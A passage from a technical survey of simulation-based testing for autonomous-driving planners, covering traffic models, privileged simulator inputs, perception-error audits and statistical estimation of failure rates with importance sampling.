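Wu and colleagues warn that a policy trained only against itself can settle into degenerate, perfectly symmetric behavior. To prevent this, they vary the reward weights and the limits on acceleration and steering across agents, and they mix in IDM vehicles and planners similar to PDM-Closed. The policy then has to cope with drivers it doesn't control, but none of those drivers is human. They also describe two other methods that keep self-play closer to human behavior. HR-PPO penalizes agents for departing from recorded driving, though Wu and colleagues object that this ties the policy to the recordings. SPACeR compares the agents with a fixed reference model.

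The Val14 scores are weak evidence about whether the policies have unusual conventions, because an IDM vehicle brakes for anything ahead of it in its lane, regardless of who should have yielded. TerraZero had also trained among IDM vehicles, so the test traffic resembled its training traffic. A test with SMART or another model fitted to human driving would be more informative.

### What it means to outscore the human recording

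In the same comparison, a replay of the human drivers scores only 82.05. The replay repeats the human's movements exactly, but the IDM vehicles around it don't follow their recorded movements. If the human entered a junction just after another car had cleared it, and the IDM version of that car takes two seconds longer, the replay drives into it, whereas a real driver would have waited. TerraZero's 12-point lead over the replay therefore doesn't show that it drives better than people.

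The individual terms support this explanation. The replay scores above 98 for both progress and comfort but only 85.69 for avoiding at-fault collisions, or roughly one collision in every seven scenarios. On the same set, Hagedorn and colleagues give the human replay 94 with replayed traffic, 80 with IDM and 76 with SMART, although the driving is the same in all three cases.

A score above 82 therefore shows that a planner handles IDM vehicles better than a replayed recording, which can't react to them. To compare a planner with people, a tester would need to have people drive in the simulator in the same traffic.

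The recording can also distort a comparison in the other direction, by penalizing planners that deviate from it. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that often chooses a different path from the human's. They ran it in 150 recorded scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset with IDM traffic and scored it on 25 rules. Two of the rules require the ego vehicle to stay close to the human's recorded position, one within 2.4 meters and the other within 4 meters.

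On those two rules, the planner scored on average 10.1 percentage points below the human replay, which gets 100 by definition. On the 16 safety and traffic rules that don't refer to the recording, it scored only 0.04 points lower. Hajieghrary and colleagues give the example of two cars that drive identically in different lanes of an empty two-lane road. The car that isn't in the lane the human used gets a lower score. They recommend reporting resemblance to the human separately from driving quality.

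The average difference across the 16 rules is tiny, but some individual rules show larger differences. Compliance fell by 2.9 points for staying off non-drivable surfaces and by 2.3 points for speed limits. Steps at which a rule doesn't apply count as compliant, which pulls every planner's score toward 100 on rules that rarely apply.

Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest that such terms partly explain the score changes in the two studies of learned traffic. The terms probably explain little of the change, because a planner doesn't have to follow the human's path to score well on nuPlan. But the score's progress term compares the distance the planner covers with the distance the human covered, so a planner that is slower for good reason can lose points.

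### Whether a planner can learn from traffic that never reacts

Canevaro and colleagues argue that replayed traffic can be the right choice for training. Their planner, DriveMLP, is a small network that learns by reinforcement learning to stay close to the human's recorded drive. Its reward at each step is

0.7 × exp(−d/(3m)) + 0.3 × exp(−|Δv|/4)

where d is the distance between the ego vehicle and the human's recorded position, m is how far the human moved during the last step, and Δv is the difference between their speeds in meters per second. A car that matches the human's speed but is 3m away gets 0.7 × 0.37 + 0.3, or 0.56.

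They argue that this reward makes sense only if the other vehicles follow the recording. If those vehicles reacted to the ego vehicle, one might end up on the human's path, and the reward would then pull the ego vehicle toward a collision. With replayed traffic, the human's path remains a sensible target as long as the ego vehicle stays near it.

Training in replayed traffic doesn't necessarily make a planner dependent on it. DriveMLP, which was trained that way, scored 90.4 on Val14 with replayed traffic and 86.5 with IDM traffic, a loss of 3.9 points. Four planners that had learned by copying recordings, without driving in a simulator, lost between 7 and 11 points. When Canevaro and colleagues trained DriveMLP's network by copying, it scored 53.6 with replayed traffic and 32.4 with IDM traffic. They suspect that planners trained by copying use the other vehicles' recorded movements as cues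 to the correct action. For example, a car behind that slows down may be a sign that the human braked. Such cues disappear when the traffic reacts to the ego vehicle.

But the defense of replayed traffic holds only for this reward. CaRL's reward is based on route completion, so it works with reactive traffic. Jaeger and colleagues report that CaRL loses only 0.7 points when IDM replaces replay, and its score with IDM traffic is 4 points higher than DriveMLP's.

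Training in replayed traffic may also teach the planner not to brake. Canevaro and colleagues end a training run when the ego vehicle deviates too far from the human, but their published condition requires a speed difference of more than 100%. A car going more than twice as fast as the human meets this condition, but a stopped car differs by exactly 100%, so its run continues. A replayed car that was following the human drives into the stopped ego vehicle, and the run ends with a penalty of −1, even if stopping was the safer choice.

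Ending the run without a penalty when a replayed car hits the ego vehicle from behind might help. Ignoring all collisions does not: DriveMLP's score with IDM traffic fell to 79.1 when collisions no longer ended the run. Canevaro and colleagues list late braking and missed gaps among the planner's remaining failures. Both would be expected after training with replayed cars, which never yield and can hit the ego vehicle when it slows down, but they don't test whether the replayed traffic is the cause.

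Testing against IDM vehicles is also lenient, because they brake when the planner misjudges a gap. A better experiment would train the same network once in replayed traffic and once in learned traffic, with a reward that works in both, and compare the two in a third kind of traffic.

### Using several kinds of traffic

No single choice avoids every error in the first table, so it helps to run the same scenarios with replayed, IDM and learned traffic and look at the runs where the results differ. If the ego vehicle fails only in replay because a car hits it from behind, the failure is probably spurious, unless the planner braked without reason. If it passes only with IDM vehicles, the tester should check how hard they had to brake for it. Logging the hardest braking the ego vehicle causes in every run makes this easy, and the tester should review anything above about 4 meters per second squared.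 If a failure occurs only in learned traffic, the tester should first check whether the other driver did something a person would do.

Limiting how hard IDM vehicles can brake and delaying their reactions by about a second makes them less forgiving. With both changes, the cut-in from the worked example ends in a crash. The delay should vary between vehicles, because otherwise a planner in training could learn to rely on its exact length.

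A policy also needs testing in traffic it didn't train with. A developer who both trains and tests a policy among IDM vehicles can't distinguish good driving from a habit of forcing others to brake.

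## Removing information that a real vehicle would not have

A planner can also score well because the simulator gives it several kinds of privileged information, meaning information that is better than a real car could get.

| Information | What the simulator can supply | What a real vehicle has |
|---|---|---|
| Positions and speeds | Exact values for every road user, without delay | Delayed estimates with errors |
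| Hidden road users | The position of a pedestrian behind a parked van | Nothing until part of her comes into view |
| Traffic lights | The current state of every light | A camera image in which the software has to find the right light |
| Route | Closely spaced points along the center of the correct lane | A navigation route and an imperfect estimate of its own position |
| Scripted events | The moment when a parked car will pull out | Cues such as a turn signal |

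How much harm this does depends on where the information enters. If the tested policy itself receives it while driving, the policy can't run on a real car without a substitute for that information. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026), a CARLA agent that received the exact coordinates of stationary obstacles avoided all 28 of them on three highway routes. After the researchers removed all six mechanisms that relied on privileged information at once, it avoided none of 9. But those mechanisms included a steering reflex and ready-made movements, so the result doesn't show how the agent would do with coordinates estimated from a camera.

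A demonstrator can also use privileged information. It drives only in the simulator, and a student policy with ordinary sensors learns to copy it. The student can run on a real car, but it may copy decisions that depend on information its sensors can't detect.

Finally, a test can skip perception and give the planner the true state of the scene, as nuPlan does. If a planner crashes even when given every road user's exact position, better sensors probably won't fix the problem. A pass is weaker evidence, because it tests only the planning. Scoring rules, however, should use the true state, since an oracle needs it to detect collisions.

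### Learning by Cheating

*Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a two-stage method that separates learning to act from learning to see. Much CARLA research still uses this method.

1. A rule-based autopilot with access to the simulator's internal state drives for about four hours. The researchers save the camera images and an overhead map for each moment. The map has seven layers: road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians, and green, yellow and red lights.
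2. A first network, the privileged agent, learns to predict the autopilot's next positions from the map. Random shifts of up to 1 meter and rotations of up to 5 degrees teach it to return to its lane.
3. A second network, the student, receives the image from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". It learns to predict the positions that the privileged agent would choose at the same moment.
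4. The student then drives in the simulator. Wherever it ends up, the privileged agent supplies the positions it should have chosen, and the student learns from those too.

Step 4 addresses a known weakness of imitation. A policy that has only copied good driving hasn't learned how to recover from a small mistake, so its mistakes accumulate. A recording doesn't show what the driver would have done half a meter further left, but the privileged agent can supply an action for any position. It can also supply an action for every command at once, so at each junction the student learns how to turn left, turn right and go straight.

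Chen and colleagues measured how often each version reached its destination in a town and weather it had not trained in.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Copy the autopilot directly | 20% |
| Copy the privileged agent on recorded drives | 16% |
| Also learn from the student's own driving | 64% |
| Learn all commands at once, on recorded drives only | 96% |
| Learn all commands at once and from the student's own driving | 100% |

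The improvement came from the extra answers the privileged agent could give; adding the agent didn't help by itself. The 20% for direct copying is low partly because the recordings contained no deliberate steering errors, which earlier methods relied on. The 100% comes from a lenient benchmark that doesn't count collisions or red-light violations as failures. On a stricter benchmark, where a serious collision counts as a failure, the student succeeded on 85% of routes in dense traffic, compared with 67% for the best earlier method.

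Chen and colleagues also tested an alternative in which one network predicts the overhead map from the camera image and another drives from the predicted map. It succeeded on only 30% to 39% of routes, or 58% to 65% when the recordings included steering errors. The first network predicted good maps on recorded drives but wrong ones from slightly unfamiliar views, and the driving network then failed.

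Running the privileged agent and the student on the same routes helps separate perception failures from driving failures. In a newer version of CARLA, the privileged agent completed 100% of the empty routes in unfamiliar weather and the student completed 70%, a gap that probably comes mostly from perception. In dense traffic they completed 45% and 39%, so most of the student's failures there would probably have happened even with perfect information.

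### Demonstrations that a student can't follow

Suppose a demonstrator passes a parked van at 10 meters per second in 98 of 100 recordings. In the other two it slows to 3, because its input includes a pedestrian standing behind the van. All 100 scenes look the same in the student's camera images. A student that minimizes its average squared error learns to pass at 9.86 meters per second every time, which is too fast if the pedestrian steps out. A careful demonstrator that couldn't see behind the van would slow down every time, and the student could copy that.

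In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) call this mismatch a visibility asymmetry and describe two others. In an uncertainty asymmetry, the demonstrator knows the exact speeds and accelerations of other vehicles, so it can drive with margins too small for a student that has to estimate those values. In an intent asymmetry, the demonstrator follows a dense route while the student receives only a single point ahead.

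To reduce the first two mismatches, Nguyen and colleagues modified PDM-Lite, the rule-based planner that PlanT 2.0 also learned from. The new demonstrator

- ignores road users outside the student's camera view, taking into account their size, the weather and the time of day
- considers only traffic lights that are in the camera's view
- drives no faster than the typical speed of nearby traffic, because the student isn't told the speed limit
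- brakes for visible hazards nearby, even if it doesn't predict a collision
- slows down at night and in heavy rain
- treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across their path.

They then trained the same student, TransFuser++, on recordings of each demonstrator, with the same amount of data and the same locations. On longest6 v2, the student's Driving Score rose from 22.5 to 34.1. The standard deviations over three training runs were 4.4 and 1.5, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. On Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of only about 150 meters each, the score rose from 83.6 to 84.9.

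The demonstrator's own Driving Score on longest6 v2 was 73 both before and after the changes. Its route completion fell from 100% to 93%, so it presumably lost fewer points to infractions. A developer comparing only the demonstrators' Driving Scores would have had no reason to prefer the new one.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most. The last three also make the demonstrator more cautious, so some of the gain may come from recordings of safer driving rather than from removing privileged information.

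### The target-point shortcut

The student's route can also contain privileged information. Many CARLA policies receive target points, which lie exactly in the center of the lane and about 30 meters apart on average. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) investigated why policies trained only on recordings stayed on their routes so well, although their steering errors should have accumulated.

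They trained two versions of TransFuser, the predecessor of TransFuser++. The version that received target points completed 84% of each route on average and never strayed from the route. The other version, which received commands such as "turn right" that contain no positions, completed 56% and strayed 0.86 times per kilometer.

When the car was forced out of its lane, its planned path bent toward the nearest target point. The recorded drives always pass through the target points, so a policy can learn to steer straight at them. If the point is close, this brings the car back to the center of the lane and cancels its accumulated steering error. If the point lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner and enters the oncoming lane.

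Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger suspected a step in TransFuser that averages features over the whole scene, which discards their locations. They replaced it with a transformer decoder that keeps the locations. Route completion rose to 93%, and collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometer. Training on shifted and rotated camera views lowered that rate further, to 0.10.

However, Nguyen and colleagues found that the shortcut persisted in TransFuser++, which already had a transformer decoder. They give two other causes. One is that a single target point doesn't specify how to reach it. If the point is in the next lane, the policy has no information about where to change lanes, and steering straight for the point is an easy default. Their car did this even when hazards were in the way.

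The other cause is where the target point enters the network. TransFuser++ adds it near the end, in a small recurrent layer that refines the path. The point therefore strongly influences steering but doesn't affect the planned speed. After leaving its route, the car can turn sharply toward the point at a speed that doesn't suit the turn.

Nguyen and colleagues removed the recurrent layer and supplied the target point together with the scene features, which raised the Driving Score on longest6 v2 from 34.1 to 40.7. Supplying the previous, current and next target points raised it to 42.1, although this gain is smaller than the variation between training runs. Weakening the shortcut also made the car deviate from the route more often, because it no longer steered back to its target points after leaving the route.

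The shortcut would be less reliable in a real car because the car's position estimate has errors. In a lane 3.5 meters wide, a sideways error of 2 meters moves a target point from the center of the lane into the next one. To check whether a policy relies on the shortcut, a tester can shift the target points sideways by 1 or 2 meters and see whether the planned path shifts with them.

### Better sensors and real recordings

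Giving the student more information is another way to reduce the mismatch. In Nguyen and colleagues' final experiments, which used 73 hours of driving instead of 40, a student with only cameras scored 43 on longest6 v2. Adding either lidar or radar raised the score to 52. Radar measures how fast objects approach, which a student would otherwise have to infer from changes in their position. The best student, which used cameras, lidar, radar and a larger image network, scored 62.

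This is much closer to the demonstrator's 73, but all the towns in that benchmark also appeared in the training data. Better demonstrations evidently didn't solve the problem of unfamiliar roads. In a town left out of training, the normalized Driving Score was 4.0, compared with 14.7 when the training data included that town and 58.5 for PDM-Lite.

Nguyen and colleagues also used their CARLA data to help train a camera-only version for three benchmarks based on real recordings.

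| Benchmark | Without CARLA data | With CARLA data | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 94.5 (human) |
| NAVSIM v2 | 28.3 | 31.4 | 51.3 (privileged planner) |
| Waymo end-to-end driving | 7.51 | 7.76 | 8.10 (human) |

These gains aren't evidence for the restricted demonstrator, because the researchers used only the perception labels from CARLA, which identify what is in each scene. They left out the demonstrator's driving because its style differed from that of the human drivers. The policy also doesn't control a real car in any of the three benchmarks.

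### How exact inputs make tight margins look safe

Testing with exact inputs hides perception failures and also makes small margins look safer than they are. Suppose a car needs 3.5 seconds to turn left across an oncoming lane. An oncoming car is 60 meters from the crossing point and appears to be traveling at 15 meters per second, so it should arrive in 4 seconds, leaving 0.5 seconds to spare. A policy that always knows the exact speed can accept every such gap without crashing, and a reward for progress encourages it to do so.

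Real sensors measure speed with some error, so an oncoming car estimated at 15 meters per second may actually be traveling at 17.5. It then covers the 60 meters in 3.43 seconds, just before the turning car clears the lane at 3.5 seconds. The margin disappears once the true speed exceeds 60/3.5, or 17.1 meters per second, which is about 2.1 above the estimate. If speed errors follow a normal distribution and the oncoming driver doesn't brake, the chance of an error this large depends on the standard deviation as follows.

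| Standard deviation of the speed error | Chance that the oncoming car arrives too early |
|---|---|
| 0 (exact input) | 0% |
| 1 m/s | 1.6% |
| 1.5 m/s | 7.7% |
| 2 m/s | 14% |

To have half a second to spare even if the oncoming car is 2.5 meters per second faster than estimated, the policy would need a gap of 70 meters (17.5 meters per second × 4 seconds). Delay also reduces the margin. If perception takes 0.2 seconds and the planner doesn't correct for it, the actual gap is 3 meters shorter than the one used in planning.

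Some researchers add realistic perception errors to planner tests. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a generative model to imitate the errors of modern object detectors. Feeding its output to a planner trained by imitation raised the planner's collision rate by up to 85%. That maximum doesn't measure the effect of ordinary noise.

These tests are still necessary when perception has high average accuracy. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes a search for errors that make a planner fail while standard perception scores stay high. In a left-turn scenario, the search found failures that involved only one, two or six missed detections. The planner's developers had tuned it to tolerate typical perception errors, but the search found combinations of errors that made it fail when they occurred at the right times. As with any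 failure search, a tester should check that a real detector could plausibly make the errors found.

### Replacing an exact map with a camera

*Sim2Real-AD* trained policies in CARLA with an exact overhead map, then replaced that map with one made from a single front camera. A network labels each pixel of the camera image as road, vehicle and so on, and a geometric projection places the labels on a flat overhead map. The resulting map marked 51% of the area as road, compared with 31% on the exact map, and its layers for lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights hardly overlapped with the exact ones.

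They also replaced the policy's direct steering and pedal commands with a desired curvature and speed, which a controller carries out. Their main policy, DriveVLM-RL, had the following success rates on ten routes.

| Map | Controls | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Original | 57% |
| Exact | New | 37% |
| From camera, with further training | New | 27% |
| From camera, without further training | Original | 20% |

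Two thirds of the drop from 57% to 27% came with the new controls. The rest came after the map was changed and is the difference between 11 and 8 successes in 30 drives, which could easily be chance.

ChatScene-SAC is the policy mentioned earlier whose collision rate fell sharply during training. The table compares results at the end of training with each of the two maps, using the new controls in both cases. The three policies differ only in their rewards. The last column is the share of episodes with a collision divided by the average distance.

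| Policy | Episodes with a collision | Average distance | Collisions per kilometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-SAC | 65% → 33% | 151 → 72 m | 4.3 → 4.6 |
| VLM-RL | 40% → 40% | 122 → 101 m | 3.3 → 4.0 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 31% → 30% | 132 → 86 m | 2.4 → 3.5 |

With the camera map, ChatScene-SAC became slightly less safe per kilometer, although it seems twice as safe per episode. It also slowed from 17.5 to 14.7 km/h, while the other two policies drove faster. The paper's own per-kilometer figures are much higher, between 14 and 26, perhaps because they are averages of the rates for individual episodes, which gives short episodes more weight. Those figures rise with the camera map for ChatScene-SAC and DriveVLM-RL but fall for VLM-RL.

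The test drives give another reason to look beyond collisions. With the exact map and the new controls, ChatScene-SAC's success and collision rates work out to 6 successes and 24 collisions in 30 drives. With the camera map, it had 6 successes, 12 collisions and 12 red-light violations, so it failed just as often despite having half as many collisions. Red-light violations were also the most common failure for the other two policies, which is consistent with the camera map's nearly useless traffic-light layer.

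The researchers then ran two of the policies in a full-size electric van, with 20 trials per task.

| Task | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a car | 18 | 14 |
| Pass a stationary obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Stop at a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian nearby | 15 | 2 |

In simulation, the same two policies had succeeded in 8 and 6 of 30 drives, so the simulated success rates did little to predict the difference. The van's success rates were higher than the simulated ones because its tasks were much easier. All van trials took place on one day in one area at no more than 15 km/h, and a separate safety layer could apply the brakes.

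### Auditing the inputs

An input audit measures how much a policy depends on information that a real car would lack.

1. List every input and trace it back to the part of the simulator that produces it. For a student policy, list the demonstrator's inputs as well.
2. For each input, write down which sensor or map would supply it on the road, with its likely error, range and delay. Remove any input that has no real source.
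3. Degrade the remaining inputs one at a time, running the same scenarios each time, and record the change.
4. Degrade all of them together.
5. Retrain the policy with the degraded inputs and repeat the test.

| Input | How to degrade it | Sign of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Positions and speeds | Add the errors and delay of a real perception system | More collisions at turns and merges |
| Hidden road users | Remove anyone the sensors couldn't detect | The car stops slowing down in time for people who step out |
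| Traffic lights | Hide distant lights and sometimes report the wrong color | More red-light violations |
| Target points | Shift them sideways | The planned path shifts too |
| Scripted events | Vary the trigger at random | The car brakes too early or too late |

The added errors should persist as real ones do. If a tester adds an independent speed error of 1 meter per second at every step, a policy that averages ten steps reduces it to about 0.3 meters per second. A real detector's error about a vehicle may last several seconds, and averaging doesn't remove it.

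Step 4 is necessary because a policy can often compensate for one missing input by using another. For example, a policy that loses its exact speed input can calculate speeds from exact positions. Suppose it has 4 collisions per 100 kilometers with exact inputs, 5 when only speeds are noisy, 5 when only positions are noisy, and 14 when both are noisy. From the single-input tests, we would have expected about 6 collisions with both noisy.

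A policy may do badly at first only because the degraded input is unfamiliar, so retraining shows whether the drop in performance is permanent. If the policy is still much worse after retraining, either the task requires better sensors or the policy needs to drive more cautiously.

For each degraded input, the tester should report average speed, distance completed, and collisions and other violations per kilometer. To test the demonstrator, the developer has to train a student on each version of it and compare the students, because the demonstrator's own score can stay the same while its student improves by 11 points.

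## Estimating a failure rate when simulated outcomes can be wrong

Developers and regulators want to know how often an automated vehicle will fail on the road. A list of failures doesn't provide that rate, even after a tester has removed the spurious ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Most of the searches described so far look for any failure, and adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely one. Estimating the probability requires a different way of choosing scenarios.

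### Why a count of failures found by search is not a rate

A search concentrates its runs on scenarios that seem likely to produce failures, so the share of runs that fail depends on the search as well as on the car. In the *SimFusion* experiments, Sorokin and colleagues ran several searches on one emergency-braking system, using the same three scenario parameters, and confirmed every failure in the same slow simulator. On average, 20% of the runs failed when the search used only the slow simulator, and 60% failed when it used SimFusion. Across six repetitions of the slow-simulator search, the share ranged from 10% to 39%. These percentages don't measure how often the system would fail when real pedestrians cross.

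The number of distinct defects isn't a substitute for a failure rate either. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing dozens of such faults found by a search may hardly change the failure rate.

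### Sampling scenarios as often as they occur

To estimate a failure rate, a tester needs an operational distribution, which gives the probability of each scenario in the area where the car will drive. Zhao and colleagues define the failure rate as the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from this distribution. If the tester draws scenarios from it at random, the share in which the car fails is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in the simulator.

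The tester can also divide the scenarios into types, test each type separately and combine the results:

rate = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

Here w is the share of driving of a given type, and θ is the failure rate within that type. Suppose a car fails in 10 per million daytime scenarios and 1,000 per million nighttime ones. If 2% of the driving is at night, the overall rate is about 30 per million. If 6% is at night, the same car's rate is about 69 per million. Within each type, the tester still has to sample scenarios at their natural frequencies or correct for the difference.

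*TeraSim* (2025) makes the same objection to simulators that run predefined scenarios. It instead reconstructs traffic whose behavior has the same statistical distribution as real driving, and counts crashes per mile.

Random sampling needs many runs when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 scenarios contains about 10 failures, and the standard error is about 32% of the estimate. Reducing that to 10% takes a million scenarios.

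Zhao and colleagues compare random sampling with dividing the runs equally among scenario types. Either can be better at finding a failure, depending on how common the affected type is in driving. Suppose a fault affects only one of 100 types and the tester has 10,000 runs. Equal division gives that type 100 runs. Random sampling gives it about 10 if it makes up 0.1% of driving and about 1,000 if it makes up 10%.

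### Correcting the simulated rate in both directions

A simulated rate can be too high because of spurious failures and too low because of missed ones. Let s be the share of sampled scenarios that fail in simulation, r the reproduction rate, and m the share of simulated passes that would really fail. Every real failure is either a simulated failure that reproduces or a simulated pass that the simulator got wrong, so

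real rate = s × r + (1 − s) × m

Suppose 40 of 100,000 randomly sampled scenarios fail in simulation. The tester runs all 40 in a reference test, and 10 prove genuine. Then s is 0.0004 and r is 0.25, so the first term, the failure rate after removing spurious failures, is 0.0001, a quarter of the simulated rate.

This estimate treats m, the share of simulated passes that would really fail, as zero. Suppose the tester also picks 3,000 of the passes at random, runs them in the reference test, and finds no failures. The chance of seeing none in 3,000 is (1 − m)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 0.001. The 95% upper bound on m is therefore about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the cleaned rate.

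The cleaned rate also has sampling error. Ten genuine failures are consistent, at 95% confidence, with an expected number between about 5 and 18. The upper end of that range corresponds to 1.8 failures per 10,000 runs, while missed failures among the passes could add up to 10 per 10,000. More simulated runs would narrow the range but would not lower the bound on missed failures. To lower that bound to 1 per 10,000, the tester would have to check about 30,000 passes without finding a failure.

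The second term can be large. When *SimFusion* reran passing scenarios in the slow simulator, up to a fifth of them failed. Those scenarios came from a search, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary driving.

### Auditing some passes more often than others

Most reference tests in a random audit of passes go to uneventful drives. The tester can instead sample suspicious passes at a higher rate, as long as each result is weighted by the number of scenarios it represents. If a pass is selected with probability π, a failure found in it counts as 1/π failures.

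Suppose 2,000 of the 99,960 passes were near misses. The tester audits 1,500 of these (π = 0.75) and 1,500 of the other 97,960 (π = 0.0153), and finds that six near misses and one ordinary pass are real failures. The six near misses count as 6/0.75, or 8, and the ordinary pass counts as 1/0.0153, or about 65. The estimate is therefore 73 missed failures in 100,000 scenarios. Scaling up the 7 failures in 3,000 audits without the weights would give 233.

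One ordinary pass contributes almost 90% of the weighted estimate, so the estimate is very uncertain. The targeted audit has also weakened the upper bound. Even if none of the 1,500 audited ordinary passes had turned out to be a failure, up to 0.2% of all ordinary passes could still be missed failures, twice the share allowed by the earlier audit of 3,000. Targeting near misses is a good way to find missed failures, but it tightens the bound only if the tester can show that most missed failures are near misses. A simulator that leaves out a sensor fault, for example, may score the affected scenario as a comfortable drive rather than a near miss.

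The same weighting applies to the reported failures when there are too many to check. If the tester audits 60 of 400 failures at random and finds that 15 are genuine, each of those 15 represents 400/60 genuine failures, so the estimated total is 100 genuine failures.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs by making dangerous scenarios more common and then correcting for it. Each scenario x gets the weight

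weight = p(x)/q(x)

where p is its probability in the operational distribution and q is its probability in the tester's sampler. The estimated rate is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out close to the car in 1 of 10,000 natural scenarios, and the sampler makes this happen in half of its runs. Each such run has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 100 of 1,000 runs end in a crash, all of them in this situation, the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 20 per million scenarios. Its standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 5.6 million runs to be that precise.

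The weights are accurate only if p is. If pedestrians step out like this ten times as often as the tester assumed, the real failure rate is ten times the estimate, and the tester could not detect the error from the runs.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a driving test based on this method. At each moment, the test selects the vehicle whose behavior matters most and makes it drive more dangerously, while the others drive naturally, so a run's weight depends only on the altered choices. If a vehicle cuts in with probability 0.001 in natural traffic and 0.1 in the test, each cut-in multiplies the run's weight by 0.01.

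A good sampler is hard to design by hand, so most methods learn one from earlier runs. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes four families of methods.

- **Multilevel splitting**, which dates from 1951, divides a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. The program keeps the worst tenth of its runs, copies and slightly alters them, and repeats. If it takes five such steps to reach actual failures, the estimated probability is 0.1⁵, or 10 per million.
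- **The cross-entropy method**, which appeared earlier as a way to find failures, starts close to natural driving, treats the worst 1% to 20% of runs as if they were failures, fits its sampling distribution to them and repeats with a stricter threshold. Researchers have used it for aircraft collision avoidance and automated driving.
- **Classification methods** train a model to predict which scenarios fail. One version learns from earlier, weaker versions of the system, which fail more often but in related ways. It then samples each scenario in proportion to p times the square root of its predicted failure probability. A scenario with a 25% predicted chance of failure comes up five times as often as an equally common one with a 1% chance.
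- **State-dependent methods** choose each disturbance during the run. If a pedestrian's next step would raise the chance of a crash from 1% to 10%, the sampler makes that step ten times as likely as in natural traffic.

All four learn from simulated outcomes, so an artifact can attract any of them.

### How an artifact can hide the genuine failures

Suppose that, under the operational distribution, a region of genuine failures has a probability of 10 per million and a region of artifacts has a probability of 1 per million. The correct simulated rate is then 11 per million, while the real rate is 10 per million. An ideal sampler would put 10/11 of its runs in the genuine region, but a learned sampler can only target failures it has already found. If severity rises gradually toward the artifact region and abruptly at the genuine one, the learned sampler will probably find the artifacts first.

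Suppose the tuned sampler puts 90% of its runs in the artifact region and 0.1% in the genuine one. A run in the artifact region has a weight of 0.000001/0.9, or about 1.1 millionths. A run in the genuine region has a weight of 0.00001/0.001, or 0.01, which is 9,000 times as large. With 1,000 runs, the campaign's result depends almost entirely on how many happen to land in the genuine region.

| Runs in the genuine region | Share of campaigns | Estimated rate per million | Standard error |
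|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 37% | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 18% | 21 | 14 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 31 or more | 17 or more |

The estimates are correct on average, but 37% of the campaigns never sample the genuine region and give an estimate 11 times too low. A tester who judges campaigns by their standard errors will trust these the most, because their standard errors are by far the smallest, about 1% of the estimate. The errors are this small because these campaigns consist of some 900 nearly identical failures with identical weights.

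Auditing the failures at first makes the estimate even lower. All 900 are spurious, so the reproduction rate and the cleaned estimate are both zero.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that this kind of error can occur without any artifact. In their example, a single normally distributed variable causes a failure if it is either very high or very low, and the sampler is centered on the high threshold. For instance, if the variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and failures occur above 4 or below −3, a sampler centered on 4 will practically never produce a value below −3. Its estimate settles at about 32 per million, while the true probability is about 1,380 per million. They also show that the apparent error can remain moderate even then, and warn that the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting are at risk.

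Their remedy, Deep-PrAE, first trains a classifier to draw a boundary around all failures, then looks for every separate part of the enclosed region and samples from each. Under certain conditions on the shape of the failure region, this gives an upper bound on the failure rate. A poor classifier makes the bound looser but still valid. The bound covers only failures in the simulator, so it is raised by simulator artifacts and doesn't account for real failures that the simulator misses.

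The tester can use the audit during the campaign instead of only at the end. Once the tester has traced the failures to an artifact, the oracle can count them as passes and the sampler can be retrained. If the sampler then puts half of its runs in the region of genuine failures, 1,000 runs give an estimate of 10 per million with a standard error of about 3%. The tester should also train several samplers from different starting points. If two of them gave estimates of 1 and 11 per million, each with a claimed error of a few percent, at least one sampler would have missed some failures.

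Importance sampling gives very little evidence about missed failures. In the example, only about 99 of the 1,000 runs fall outside both regions, and these represent almost all natural driving. If the tester audits all 99 and none fails, the upper bound on the rate of missed failures is still about 3%, or 30,000 per million. The tester therefore needs a separate sample from the operational distribution to audit passes.

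### Combining many simulated results with a few trusted ones

The decomposition treats each outcome as a pass or a fail. Control variates, an older statistical technique, also work for continuous measurements such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use it to combine n scenarios tested both in reality and in simulation with k scenarios tested only in simulation:

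estimate = average of (F − βG) over the n pairs + β × average of G over the k simulations

F is the real result, G is the simulated one, and β controls how much the simulated results affect the estimate. If the n paired scenarios are unusually easy by chance, G will be better there than in the k other scenarios, and the formula corrects for that. A constant error in the simulator cancels out because G is added once and subtracted once.

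With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

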